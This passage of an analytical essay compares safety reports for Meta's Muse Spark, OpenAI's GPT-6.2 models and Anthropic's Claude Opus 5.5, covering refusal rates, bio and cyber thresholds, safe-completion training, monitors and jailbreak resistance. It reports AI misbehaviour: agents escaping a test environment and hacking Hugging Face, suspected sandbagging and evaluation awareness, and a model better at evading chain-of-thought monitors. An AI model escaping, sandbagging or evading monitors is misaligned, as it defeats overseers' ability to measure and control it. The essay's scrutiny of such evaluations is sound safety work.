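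Different policies may also explain some of the gaps. GPT-5.4 refused 8.6% of the labelled virology questions and Gemini 2.2%. Rates that low suggest that OpenAI and Google didn't intend those models to refuse most such questions, at least from developers, some of whom may be researchers with good reasons to ask.

The bias sometimes works against Meta. On the adapted StrongREJECT test, Meta compared Muse Spark without product safeguards to rival models that may have kept some of theirs. Meta had arranged for the optional filters to be off, but any checks built into the rivals' interfaces remained.

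The rivals' figures also differ between Meta's summary table and its chart. The table gives BioTIER refusal rates of 75.4% for GPT-5.4 and 59.2% for Gemini, while the chart gives 74.7% and 61.5%. The ranking is the same in both. Meta also writes that its product matched or exceeded the others under fixed attacks, but on one of the five BioTIER attacks Claude refused 94.4% of prompts and Meta AI refused 92.6%. That gap is small and could be due to chance.

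### A "moderate" cyber rating based on limited ability

Meta rated Muse Spark "moderate or lower" for cybersecurity even before counting its safeguards. The framework's cyber outcomes are autonomous attacks on whole networks, automated discovery and exploitation of software flaws, and large-scale fraud and extortion. Meta concluded that the model was not capable enough to contribute substantially to any of them.

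The best evidence concerns attacks on networks. Irregular, an outside company, gave Muse Spark 27 self-contained challenges and ten multi-stage attack scenarios, with 20 attempts at each. The model solved 19 of the challenges but none of the scenarios. It could often start an attack but could not move through a network to reach its objective.

Muse Spark was also worse than Claude Opus 4.6 at reproducing flaws in real open-source software. It succeeded on 43.5% of tasks, while Anthropic had reported 66.6% for Claude. A poor testing setup can make a model look less capable than it is, so Meta also ran Claude in the setup it used for Muse Spark. Claude scored 72.2%, which suggests that Muse Spark's lower score was due to the model rather than the setup.

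Meta's case on fraud is less convincing. In simulated conversations with a sceptical victim, Muse Spark scored 57.3 out of 100, slightly above the best of four open-weight models, which scored 54.0. Meta still considered the risk moderate because an analysis by Charlemagne Labs, which designed the test, found that persuasion was not the main obstacle to scaling up scams. Meta reports the analysis's conclusions but not the cost estimates behind them.

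Unlike the weapons rating, a rating based on limited ability doesn't depend on a filter that someone might bypass. But it could quickly become outdated if Meta improves the model or gives it better tools.

### Content safety without figures

The final chapter, only three pages long, covers harms outside the three catastrophic domains. Meta tested Meta AI in dozens of categories, including child safety, violent crime, and suicide and self-harm. For each category, it measured the violation rate on prompts kept out of the training data, using AI graders calibrated against human judgements. It tested different languages and types of input and output separately, and applied stricter rules for users under 18.

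Meta publishes none of the violation rates. It says the product met its launch requirements in every category it assessed, but doesn't say what those requirements were. The requirements took into account how competitors' assistants performed, so meeting them may show only that Meta AI compares reasonably well with other products.

Meta discusses two categories as examples, suicide/self-harm and violent crime. For child safety, it reports only that the category is on the list and that Meta AI passed, without saying how many prompts it used, how often the product failed or what failure rate would have delayed the launch. Meta can't publish child safety prompts, but it could publish a rate, as OpenAI does for its "sexual/minors" category.

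In the weapons chapter, Meta reports refusal rates for chemical weapons to a tenth of a percentage point, in several languages and under five kinds of attack, but parents have to rely on the company's assurances about how Meta AI handles child safety.

### What changed in the June report

Meta's *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report* (June 3, 2026) covers a version of Muse Spark that coordinates several AI agents and reasons longer about each question. The ratings did not change, and Meta relied on the same safeguards as before.

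Contemplating scored somewhat higher on most of the dual-use biology tests. Its virology score rose from 49.7% to 51.9%, and its score for finding errors in laboratory protocols rose from 87.3% to 93.7%. Meta describes the improvement as consistent, although the molecular biology score fell from 54.4% to 52.0%. Meta did not repeat the bottleneck tasks, so it did not directly measure whether the extra reasoning would help with the obstacles that had contributed to the original rating.

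Refusals on BioTIER fell from 98.0% to 95.4%, so the number of prompts answered rose from about 10 to about 23 of the 501. Claude Opus 4.6 had also scored 95.4%, so Meta no longer led on this test, though it still claimed state-of-the-art refusals across a range of benchmarks. The chemical refusal rate rose slightly to 99.8%.

For cybersecurity, Meta assumed that Contemplating was no better than Muse Spark at carrying out attacks and checked this with a small experiment. Repeated attempts by Muse Spark did better than a setup similar to Contemplating at every budget from $10 to $500 per challenge. Meta also acknowledged that its comparison with rivals on cyber misuse was not like for like, because businesses using the rivals' developer interfaces may face looser content rules than consumers do.

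The June report gives no new results for adaptive attacks across general harms and has no content-safety chapter.

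## GPT-6.2: tracked categories, capability levels and safe completions

OpenAI explains its choice of critical risks more fully than Meta does. Under its Preparedness Framework, the company tracks a risk only if it meets five criteria, and each tracked category has two capability levels that require extra safeguards. In November 2026 OpenAI used this system to rate GPT-6.2 Astra, its model for the hardest work, and GPT-6.2 Sol, a cheaper model for everyday tasks. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) reports the ratings in full.

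### Five criteria for a tracked category

OpenAI first published the framework in December 2023 and rewrote it in April 2025. In the 2025 edition, it defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or economic damage of hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI tracks an area of ability if the risk is:

- plausible, meaning that OpenAI can identify a causal path from a frontier model to severe harm;
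- measurable, meaning that tests can follow how close a model comes to enabling the harm;
- severe, by the definition above;
- net new, meaning that the same kind of attacker could not have done it at the same scale or cost with the tools of 2021;
- instantaneous or irremediable, meaning that people feel the harm at once or have no feasible way to repair it.

Biological weapons fit these criteria well. A pathogen can spread before anyone identifies it, and nobody can recall it. Although states built biological weapons long before AI could help, the threat still counts as net-new because a beginner who built one with a chatbot's help would be a new kind of attacker. The risk is hard to measure, however, because nobody can run the real test.

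Cyberattack fits less neatly, because criminals already break into companies without AI and victims can often restore their systems from backups. The argument for tracking it is that a model that found and exploited flaws in thousands of systems by itself could do damage on a scale that no existing gang has the staff for. A long failure of hospital or power systems could also kill people before anyone restored a backup. Cyber ability is easier to measure than biological ability, because testers can check whether an exploit works.

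Persuasion doesn't meet the criteria for a tracked category. OpenAI tracked it under the 2023 framework but dropped it in 2025, and now addresses it through its rules for model behaviour and limits on political use. A model that swayed millions of voters could do great damage, but the damage would probably build up slowly enough for people to respond, and it's hard to see what score on a persuasion test would correspond to thousands of deaths.

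OpenAI's framework defines severity by casualties and financial losses, which also helps explain why the company scores sexual content involving minors with its ordinary content categories, even though each case is grave. Nuclear and radiological weapons fall in between, in "research categories" that OpenAI studies without setting High and Critical levels. Tracked risks must be measurable, so a harm that nobody yet knows how to test for can't become a tracked category, however bad it would be.

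### What High and Critical mean

| Category | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole process of making a threat without a person |
| Cybersecurity | Removes bottlenecks to large operations, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without a person, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack from a broad goal |
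| AI self-improvement | Helps each OpenAI researcher as much as a very good mid-career engineer would | Automates AI research completely, or produces a new generation of model in about a fifth of the usual time |

The table paraphrases the 2025 edition, which defines a "novice" as someone with a basic technical background in the field. A model can therefore reach the High level for biology without being able to help people who lack that background.

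OpenAI was revising the framework in August 2026, but its account of Astra's cyber rating in September still matched the first half of the 2025 definition of Critical, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026).

OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it releases a model that reaches High capability. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI also needs them during development, when the model might do harm without any customer using it. This became a practical concern in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI paused some training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks to improve isolation and monitoring. It held back certain larger training runs for longer and restarted one of them on August 28, under new security requirements.

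OpenAI can rate a model High or Critical as a precaution, without having shown that the model has the ability. It gave GPT-5 a precautionary High rating in biology, as it had done with ChatGPT agent earlier in 2025. On August 7, 2026, it took the same approach to cyber, announcing that it could not rule out Critical ability based on test results and expert assessments. This approach is cautious, but it makes the ratings harder to interpret, because the same rating can mean that OpenAI has demonstrated an ability or only that it can't rule one out.

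### The November ratings

| Model | Biological and chemical | Cybersecurity | AI self-improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | High | High | Below High |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | High | Critical | Below High |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | High | Critical | High |

The ratings for GPT-5.6 Sol come from OpenAI's system card for the model, published earlier in 2026. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) gives the ratings for the two newer models.

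Sol's Critical rating for cyber deserves more attention than it got, because *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* recommends Sol as OpenAI's "go-to model for everyday work". OpenAI announced its first Critical model in September, and by November it was offering one for routine tasks. The safeguards therefore have to work on a very large amount of ordinary traffic.

Astra is the first model OpenAI has released at the High level for self-improvement. The tests included diagnosing failed research experiments and reducing the time it takes to train a small language model. In this category, unlike weapons, the model itself could be the source of the harm. OpenAI's examples include a model that corrupts the research used to judge its successors, for instance by altering evaluation results in ways that look like ordinary work.

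### Why the biology results disagree

OpenAI's four main tests for the High level in biology cover laboratory protocols, troubleshooting, knowledge of biological risks and virology. Some of the most informative figures are for GPT-Rosalind-6, a version of GPT-6 Astra for life scientists that came out on October 30. For the knowledge test, which OpenAI developed with Gryphon Scientific, the model answered each question 32 times and OpenAI scored the most common answer. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026) reports that the model got 78.3% right.

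The model might refuse questions it could answer, so OpenAI also calculated a score that counts refusals as correct. That score was 85.0%, above the indicative threshold of 80%. With this adjustment, the model exceeded the High thresholds on three of the four tests.

According to Zvi Mowshowitz's review of the card in his newsletter thezvi, GPT-6.2 Astra did slightly worse than GPT-6 Astra on the High-level tests and slightly better overall on the Critical-level ones. That is strange because OpenAI calls it the best model in the world for scientists and reports in its launch post that it scored nine percentage points higher than its predecessor on a benchmark of scientific work.

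Outside testers did not settle the question. Sequitur Research found large improvements in biology, while SecureBio found some improvements and some regressions.

Mowshowitz suspects that GPT-6.2 Astra was sandbagging, or deliberately doing worse on tests than it could. He thinks that it recognised the evaluations and was less inclined to do well. OpenAI did find more signs of evaluation awareness in it than in GPT-6 Astra, which gives his suspicion some support, but a model can notice a test and still do its best. It would also be odd for the model to hold back on dangerous biology yet do so much better on Sequitur's tests. The tests may measure different skills, and small declines on a few of them could be chance. The lower scores are still only weak evidence that the model became less dangerous.

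Turner (2026) quotes several of OpenAI's newer biology tests at length in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*. In one, the model reads about an experiment and estimates the probability that it supports a given hypothesis. The test uses 21 private results that OpenAI collected from seven academics, so the model could not have memorised the answers from published papers. In another, the model has to develop new methods for prediction problems in computational biology, and OpenAI grades the methods separately for accuracy and novelty. The idea is that scientific creativity might lead to dangerous research that nobody thought to test for.

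Sequitur ran a simulation in which Astra designed and carried out several weeks of laboratory work on harmless organisms, operated the instruments and recovered from its own mistakes. No one guided it after a run started. This is close to the part of the Critical definition about completing the process without a person, although the simulation assumed an advanced, well-equipped facility. OpenAI says it does not yet have an indicative threshold for a concerning result, so even a very high score would not automatically lead to a Critical rating.

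OpenAI also invited two leading experts in pandemic science to look for dangerous ideas using a version of Astra without its usual guardrails. Turner reports that the experts concluded the model struggled to combine known concepts into creative or novel threats. OpenAI withheld the details because publishing them could be risky.

The experts used short, open-ended prompts to simulate someone without specialist knowledge. But the Critical level concerns what the model could do for an expert, who would presumably ask better questions and recognise a promising answer. The result is therefore much less reassuring about experts than about amateurs looking for ideas. OpenAI has begun preparing for a model that crosses the Critical threshold and is developing four scenarios to guide its safeguards.

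### Cyber ability beyond Critical

The evidence on cyber ability is also mixed, but this doesn't affect the rating. Britain's AI Security Institute placed GPT-6.2 Astra at the frontier, while the security company Irregular found no improvement over GPT-6 Astra. Mowshowitz reads the results as a moderate gain overall. He also points out that OpenAI has no level above Critical. A customer or regulator who follows only the ratings therefore can't tell a model that just reaches Critical from one that is far beyond it.

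### How safe completions work

OpenAI's main method of safety training for harmful requests is called safe completions. OpenAI introduced it with GPT-5 and used it to train all the models in that system.

Previously, OpenAI trained its models to either comply with a request or refuse it. That works well when a request is clearly harmless or clearly malicious, but badly for dual-use subjects, because a nurse and a poisoner might ask the same question about a toxin. A model that answers in full whenever the user seems innocent will help a poisoner who sounds innocent, and it will refuse a nurse whom it misjudges.

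Safe completions shift attention from the user's intent to the content of the answer. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), by Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues at OpenAI, describes the method, which has two training stages.

OpenAI first fine-tunes the model on examples of good answers. Depending on the request, the model should help fully, help only in as much detail as the policy allows, or decline and suggest something safer.

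The second stage is reinforcement learning. The model writes answers to a prompt, and graders give each answer a safety score *s* and a helpfulness score *h*, both between 0 and 1. The safety score reflects how well the answer follows the content policy. An answer can earn a good helpfulness score by doing what the user asked, or by explaining why it can't and pointing to a useful alternative. The reward is

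*r* = *s* × *h*.

Training then makes answers with higher rewards more likely.

Suppose that someone asks a dual-use question about a toxin. The scores in this table are invented:

| Answer | Safety | Helpfulness | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full technical detail | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| "I can't help with that" | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.10 |
| Symptoms, first aid and safe handling | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.60 |

The third answer scores highest by a wide margin. The bare refusal is perfectly safe but gets a low total score, so the scoring favors answers that also say something useful within safe limits. Because the safety and helpfulness scores are multiplied, an answer with a safety score of zero gets a total of zero, however helpful it is.

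Yuan and colleagues compared GPT-5 with o3, an earlier OpenAI model trained to refuse, and also ran a controlled experiment on the two training methods. They found that safe completions made models safer, especially on dual-use prompts, and considerably more helpful. The mistakes that the models still made were less severe. The controlled experiment is the better evidence because GPT-5 differed from o3 in many ways besides its safety training.

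Safe-completion training still depends on a policy that correctly separates acceptable answers from unacceptable ones. It also scores each answer separately, so someone could try to assemble something dangerous from many answers that are each acceptable. OpenAI needs to monitor across conversations to catch this.

### What the challenging-prompt scores measure

The safe completions chapter of the GPT-6 Astra card has a section on OpenAI's "evaluations with challenging prompts". The equivalent table in the GPT-5.2 card lists harm categories in rows and models in columns, so readers can compare a new model with its predecessor. Each score is the share of answers that stayed within policy, so a small rise from 0.90 to 0.95 means that the rate of violations has halved.

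OpenAI calls this measure "not_unsafe", and both a blunt refusal and a careful, useful answer pass it. The table therefore covers safety but not helpfulness, the other aim of safe-completion training, and a model could improve its score by becoming less helpful. The measure also counts a slightly over-detailed answer and a disastrous one as the same failure, so it can't show whether mistakes have become less severe.

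OpenAI's choice of prompts makes its models harder to compare. Its earlier tests had become too easy, so it built the harder set around cases in which its existing models "were not yet giving ideal responses". This is a sensible way to find weaknesses, but a new model will tend to do better than an old one on prompts the old one got wrong, even if both are equally likely to make mistakes in general. Some of the new model's mistakes will be on prompts outside the set. A gain over the model whose failures supplied the prompts is therefore weaker evidence of improvement than the same gain on a random sample, and a decline is more worrying.

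Refusal rates could make a model trained on safe completions look more dangerous than it is, because a tester who counts only refusals would mark a safe partial answer as a failure. Safe partial answers might account for some of the 34% of high-risk biology prompts that GPT-5.6 Sol did not refuse in SecureBio's test. SecureBio reports that the best models refuse more than 90% by combining safeguards in the model and the system.

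### Monitors, account bans and approved users

In its tracked categories, OpenAI backs up safety training with automated monitors and account suspensions.

Business Today's *OpenAI's GPT 5 was labelled a high risk AI model*, relaying reporting by The Wall Street Journal, describes a group of ChatGPT users who asked about biological weapons and how to make poisons. OpenAI's systems blocked most of the requests, but some users received step-by-step answers that a person with high-school biology could follow. OpenAI later suspended the accounts. A suspension can stop someone from asking again and may help investigators, but the user still has any answer already given. This matters more for biology than for most other subjects, because one good answer might be useful for years.

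With Astra, OpenAI began monitoring the model as well as the user. It now checks for misaligned behaviour whenever outside customers use Astra with tools, which it says takes significant computing power. It also requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before release. OpenAI says its Safety Advisory Group may review these decisions and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them.

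Another safeguard protects the model's hidden reasoning. A rival or criminal could use a model's outputs to train a second model with similar abilities but no safeguards, and the reasoning behind an answer is especially useful for this. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* reports that automated attackers recovered hidden reasoning in 54.0% of attempts on average against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards, and in 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra with updated safeguards. The attackers adapted as they went, which makes this a much harder test than a fixed list of prompts. However, OpenAI changed the model and the safeguards together, so the figures don't show which change lowered the rate.

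The last major safeguard is trusted access, which gives approved users a version that refuses less. When GPT-6.2 Astra launched, OpenAI planned to reduce cybersecurity refusals only for a small group approved separately for a programme called Daybreak Red. Approval applies to a particular field and use, and OpenAI still monitors these users and restricts the most dangerous kinds of help.

### GPT-Rosalind-6: the same model with fewer refusals

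GPT-Rosalind-6 is an example of trusted access in biology. OpenAI launched the first Rosalind model as a research preview in April 2026. It opened the series to eligible organisations worldwide in September, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026).

An organisation must show that it has a legitimate mission in the life sciences, a credible use for the model and proper control over who can use it. OpenAI has a separate route for government bodies, limited to approved work on biosecurity, health preparedness and biodefence. Customers must also have a qualified person review the model's results before they inform experiments, publications or important decisions. OpenAI says the model still refuses requests for help making biological weapons.

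The model appears to offer substantial benefits to approved scientists. It scored 49.6% in medicinal chemistry, up from 28.9% for the previous version, GPT-Rosalind-5.5, and 61.3% on tasks contributed by working scientists, up from 44.0%. These are OpenAI's own results at the highest reasoning budget it tested.

Rosalind is also unusually useful for studying refusals. According to Infobae, it has the same weights as GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI changed only what the model will answer and who can use it.

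| Biological risk knowledge test | Refused | Correct, with refusals counted as wrong |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 29.2% | 63.3% |
| GPT-Rosalind-6 | 9.4% | 78.3% |

Rosalind's refusal rate was about 20 percentage points lower, and its accuracy was 15 points higher. If little else differed between the runs, it got roughly three quarters of the extra questions it answered right. This supports OpenAI's practice of adjusting scores for refusals fairly strongly, though counting every refusal as correct somewhat overstates what the model can do. The estimate is rough because OpenAI does not seem to count refusals exactly the same way in all its figures.

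The comparison also makes it harder to separate safety training from system safeguards. Astra's training must have given it the ability to refuse, but since the weights are identical, something outside them determines whether it refuses 29% of these questions or 9%. A refusal rate for "the model alone" may therefore depend on settings that OpenAI can change quickly. Someone who stole the weights might be able to change those settings too, so the case for the model's safety also depends on its physical and digital security. Campus Technology lists encryption of saved copies among the protections that OpenAI introduced for Astra.

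Version 5.5 of Rosalind refused only 1.8% of the questions on the same test. Approved users now face about five times as many refusals, and OpenAI has kept the eligibility rules unchanged, so Rosalind is not simply becoming more permissive.

On the day it released Rosalind, OpenAI corrected one of SecureBio's results in the GPT-6 Astra card. Astra's score on a test called World Class Bio fell from 61.6% to 59.2%, because Astra had been allowed to search the web in the original run and the other models had not. The correction is small, but it shows that a difference in test conditions can be mistaken for a difference between models.

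### Weaker resistance to jailbreaks

OpenAI reports that it saw "regressions in jailbreak resistance" in GPT-6.2 and responded by changing both models' refusal boundaries for high-risk requests. Mowshowitz praises the company for reporting this plainly but says the problem is only partly mitigated.

GPT-6 Astra did well in the cyber jailbreak tests, but two and a half months later the next models in the family were easier to jailbreak in at least some respects. Resistance to jailbreaks evidently doesn't carry over automatically from one model to the next, so customers who move to a newer version can't assume the old figures still apply.

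Widening the refusal boundary to cover more high-risk requests is a reasonable repair, but it probably doesn't fix the underlying problem. An attacker has to push the model further to get a dangerous answer, but the model doesn't necessarily get better at recognising manipulation. A wider boundary can also lead the model to refuse more legitimate questions, especially from biologists and security researchers.

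Weaker resistance makes the monitors more important. But OpenAI found that, in some tests, GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors that read its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. Mowshowitz expects this kind of monitoring to lose much of its value where it matters most, though he accepts that monitors can still catch some attempts at sabotage or escape when they also see what the model does.

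## Claude Opus 5.5: a biological weapons threshold and layered safeguards

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, a general-purpose model for coding and professional work, on September 22, 2026. Anthropic's conclusions about the model's biological weapons risk depend heavily on how well experts perform when they work with it, and much of the protection comes from classifiers outside the model. Anthropic also sells another model under two names, Fable and Mythos, with different safeguards for each, so the effect of these external safeguards is easier to see than usual.

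### Known weapons and novel ones

Anthropic (2023) published the first version of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September of that year. Version 3.3 took effect in May 2026. It has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, which differ from the levels that Meta calls by the same names:

- CB-1 concerns non-novel weapons. A model reaches it by significantly helping people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then use a weapon that could cause catastrophic damage.
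- CB-2 concerns novel weapons. A model reaches it by functionally substituting for the scarce experts whose absence is now the main barrier to developing them.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, the model before Opus 5.5, explains CB-2 using the example of a well-resourced team that would normally have to recruit one of a few world-leading specialists. The model crosses the threshold if the team could complete the whole project with the model instead of the specialist.

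CB-1 is close to OpenAI's High level for biology. CB-2 looks harder to reach than the corresponding part of OpenAI's Critical level, because CB-2 requires the model to replace an expert rather than help one.

Anthropic says it is difficult to know with full confidence whether a model has passed CB-1. As a precaution, it treats its recent models as if they had and applies protections that include real-time classifiers, controls on who can get an exemption from them, payments to people who report weaknesses, rapid responses to new jailbreaks, and security against theft of the model. In the Opus 5 card, Anthropic judges that these measures make the catastrophic risk "low but still not negligible".

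### How the wording of CB-2 changed

Anthropic has described the more serious weapons threshold in at least three ways. In March 2025, it added a threshold for models that could help moderately resourced state programmes substantially improve their weapons development. By early 2026, the threshold concerned help for "moderately resourced expert-backed teams", according to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, an entry in a database that tracks changes to companies' terms and policies. Version 3.3 of the policy introduced the current test, which is whether a model can substitute for a specialist. It took effect on May 26, 2026, two days before Anthropic published the Claude Opus 4.8 card, which used the new wording.

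Anthropic wrote in its log of policy changes that the change was meant to "better track the threat model of concern", and ConductAtlas notes that the company presented it as a clarification.

Almost any good tool helps an expert team, so a threshold based on help must also specify how much help is too much. The new wording has the advantage of referring to a missing specialist, which is a more definite obstacle and plausibly does stop such projects.

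Still, the change looks like more than a clarification. Suppose a model saves a team of trained biologists several weeks of work but can't do anything they couldn't eventually have done themselves. It has helped the team without replacing anyone, so it might have reached the old threshold but would fall short of the new one. Anthropic therefore probably raised the threshold just as its models were becoming more useful to experts, and a statement from April 2026 that a model was below CB-2 doesn't mean quite the same thing as one from September.

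### The case for placing Opus 5.5 below CB-2

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 argues mainly by comparison with Claude Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic had already placed below CB-2. Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 across Anthropic's tests, and it had not improved on several of the weaknesses that Anthropic considered disqualifying in the earlier model. Anthropic concluded that these weaknesses still limited Opus 5.5's ability to substitute for scarce human expertise.

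The judgement about Opus 5.5 can therefore be no more certain than the one about Mythos 5.1. Anthropic holds the Mythos 5.1 judgement "with some uncertainty", according to its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1.

Anthropic uses both automated tests and exercises with people. Two of the automated tests are relevant to CB-2. One tests modelling and designing RNA sequences, and the other tests predicting how the protein shells of a virus used in gene therapy will behave. These tests are easy to repeat on each new model, but they cover narrow skills, so Anthropic doesn't rely on them alone. Opus 5 performed about as well as Mythos 5 on the automated tests, and slightly better on some, but Anthropic still judged Mythos 5 to be the stronger model in this field because of other evidence.

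*Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment, similarly found that most of the determination is based on problems experts and non-experts had using the model in red-teaming exercises. The model failed to provide strategic judgement, expert-level ideas and well-calibrated technical guidance. The newest automated test for CB-2 that the reviewers knew of was from the Opus 4.8 card in May.

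The weaknesses have been much the same since at least April, when Anthropic assessed an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview. *Section 2*, an online summary of that assessment, lists poor strategic judgement, difficulty telling workable approaches from unworkable ones, and a preference for complicated solutions over practical ones. At least twelve experts red-teamed the model, and their median rating of its uplift was 2 out of 4. They found that it saved meaningful time but did not consistently offer new insights. In a separate trial on virology protocols, people using the model averaged 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for those using Opus 4.6, and nobody produced a complete protocol.

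Those results support the verdict, but critical failures fell by about a third from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview. A few more drops of that size could remove much of the evidence the verdict depends on.

How reassuring the model's poor judgement is depends on who is using it. A team without a specialist might follow a confident wrong answer for months, which is good reason to think the model can't replace one. A team with some expertise could reject the bad ideas and keep the useful ones. This second case matters because CB-2 concerns well-resourced teams, and it is harder to test.

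Anthropic's rating also doesn't determine which safeguards a model gets. Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 are both above CB-1 and below CB-2, but Anthropic gave Opus 5 the same protections as Opus 4.8 and gave Opus 5.5 the broader biological safeguards developed for Fable. In *Claude Opus 5*, Zvi Mowshowitz asked why Fable needed the stricter classifiers if Opus 5, which looked marginally better at virology, did not. Anthropic answered that Opus 5 was weaker in other ways, such as checking its own work unproductively and tending to over-engineer. By September, the gap with Fable had narrowed enough that Anthropic applied the stricter classifiers to Opus 5.5.

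### Expert teams and the missing score

Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 on November 9, 2026, and reported a further exercise in which teams of experts used the model. Mowshowitz quotes the card's results in thezvi. The participants worked on a scenario about either bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) or rare-earth elements. These subjects presumably let Anthropic study the relevant skills without asking anyone to plan a weapon.

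Thirteen of the 16 participants in the bacteriophage scenario and 14 of the 16 in the rare-earth scenario said they couldn't have completed the task within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without Mythos 5.2 would take 15 working days (120 hours at eight hours a day), up from 8.4 days for Opus 5.5.

The quality of the work was much less impressive. No report in these exercises has yet scored higher than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic found "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment", such as citing papers that were only superficially relevant and mistaking small variations on existing work for new ideas. It concluded that the model was very good at reviewing literature and computational analysis but poor at judging what was new or important.

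These results fit Anthropic's verdict, because a plan that experts consider unworkable is of little use even if someone produces it quickly. But graders and participants estimated the time savings. Anthropic could have measured them directly with a control group working without the model, as in Meta's 2024 studies. The teams also reported significant problems with the product and its tools, so they might have produced better plans with the same model in a better setup.

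Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 is below CB-2, but objects that Anthropic doesn't say what result would have changed its mind. Each model does a little better than the last, and each time Anthropic judges that the improvement isn't enough to reach the threshold. He doubts that this method will identify the model that finally crosses the threshold before it does so.

This is a strong objection. Anthropic can reasonably reply that any number chosen in advance might be wrong, since nobody knows what feasibility score corresponds to a real ability to replace a specialist. But it could name a score that would trigger a closer investigation without basing the whole decision on it. For example, if it had said in April that a feasibility score of 5 would require an outside review, readers could now see how far Mythos 5.2 was from that score.

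The same policy has a numerical threshold for AI research, which is whether AI has doubled the pace of progress in AI capabilities. For Opus 5.5, Anthropic reported no sustained twofold acceleration that it could attribute to AI. It reached the same conclusion for Mythos 5.2, but Mowshowitz objected that the estimate was 1.88, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.62 to 2.28, and that 32 of 100 reruns of the calculation gave 2 or more. METR, a research group that tests frontier models, had estimated about 1.9 and possibly as much as 3.

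The day after releasing Mythos 5.2, Anthropic acknowledged in an investor filing that it had met the AI research threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models, as the policy allows. The number had given outsiders something specific to challenge, although the decision still required judgment.

### Cyberattack in a separate chapter

Anthropic's cards report cyber tests in their own chapter, separate from the Responsible Scaling Policy chapter, which covers chemical and biological weapons, AI research and the risk of misaligned models. Anthropic still has a threshold for cyber. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic places Mythos 5.2 below "Tier 2", the level at which a model could conduct complete cyber operations by itself, develop new kinds of attack and adapt to stay inside a system. The tiers probably come from Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework, a separate document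 that explains how the company meets legal requirements.

OpenAI, by contrast, makes cybersecurity one of its three tracked categories, and it rated GPT-6 Astra and both GPT-6.2 models Critical in it. The two companies' cyber ratings are hard to compare because Anthropic's Tier 2 requires both autonomy and new kinds of attack, while OpenAI's Critical level requires only one of these.

Anthropic's evidence shows that the Opus line's cyber capabilities improved rapidly. In July, Opus 5 had become better at finding software flaws but was still substantially behind Mythos 5 at exploiting them. Anthropic had not trained Opus 5 specifically for cyber tasks. In September, Opus 5.5 equalled or exceeded Mythos 5.1 on every cyber test in its card. Anthropic still saw "no indication that it can develop novel offensive capabilities", which is a narrower claim than saying the model would be of little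 use to an attacker.

Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that the newer Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 published software flaws in a test. Opus 5.5 found 81.3% with its safeguards off. On a test of exploiting flaws, Mythos 5.2 completed 341 of 869 tasks, though some of the 869 have no solution.

These tests measure separate skills, whereas Tier 2 describes a whole operation. A model could be extremely good at finding and exploiting individual flaws and still get lost in a large network, as Muse Spark did. One of Anthropic's exploitation tests is now essentially saturated, so it won't measure further progress. Mowshowitz asks the same question about Tier 2 as about CB-2, and again there is no stated result that would meet the threshold.

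### Small declines on harmful requests

Anthropic tests how the model responds to ordinary harmful requests separately from its capability thresholds. In single-turn tests, the model gets one request and a grader checks whether its answer is harmless. In multi-turn tests, a simulated user continues the conversation, which gives the model more chances to make a mistake. Anthropic also sends harmless requests on sensitive subjects to measure over-refusal.

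| Test | Result for Opus 5.5 compared with Opus 5 |
|---|---|
| Single-turn harmful requests | Slightly fewer harmless answers, mainly on illegal substances |
| Multi-turn: biological weapons | Better |
| Multi-turn: tracking and surveillance | Worse |
| Multi-turn: influence operations | Worse |
| Child safety and mental health | Comparable |
| Election integrity | Slightly lower, within the margin of error |

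Opus 5.5 rarely refused harmless requests. Anthropic describes the model's overall performance as broadly comparable to Opus 5's, which is fair because most of the changes seem small. The declines still matter because Opus 5.5 is more capable, so its harmful answers are likely to do more damage than Opus 5's even if both models give them at the same rate.

Other recent Claude models slipped too. Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable answers to single-turn harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models, and Mowshowitz found noticeable slippage on some of these tests for Mythos 5.2. He wasn't very worried, because most of the scores were still very high and he suspects that the model was often right and the grading rules wrong. He may be right, since a capable model might recognise that a suspicious-looking question is harmless. But the same explanation could excuse any bad result,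 so someone would have to read a sample of the failed answers to check it.

Anthropic found that the safety instructions in the system prompt of its claude.ai app improved how Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 handled harmful requests. Meta found the opposite with its own product, whose system prompt made Muse Spark more willing to comply. Developers who use Anthropic's models through its API don't automatically get the benefit, because the API doesn't add the same prompt.

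### Agents without the production safeguards

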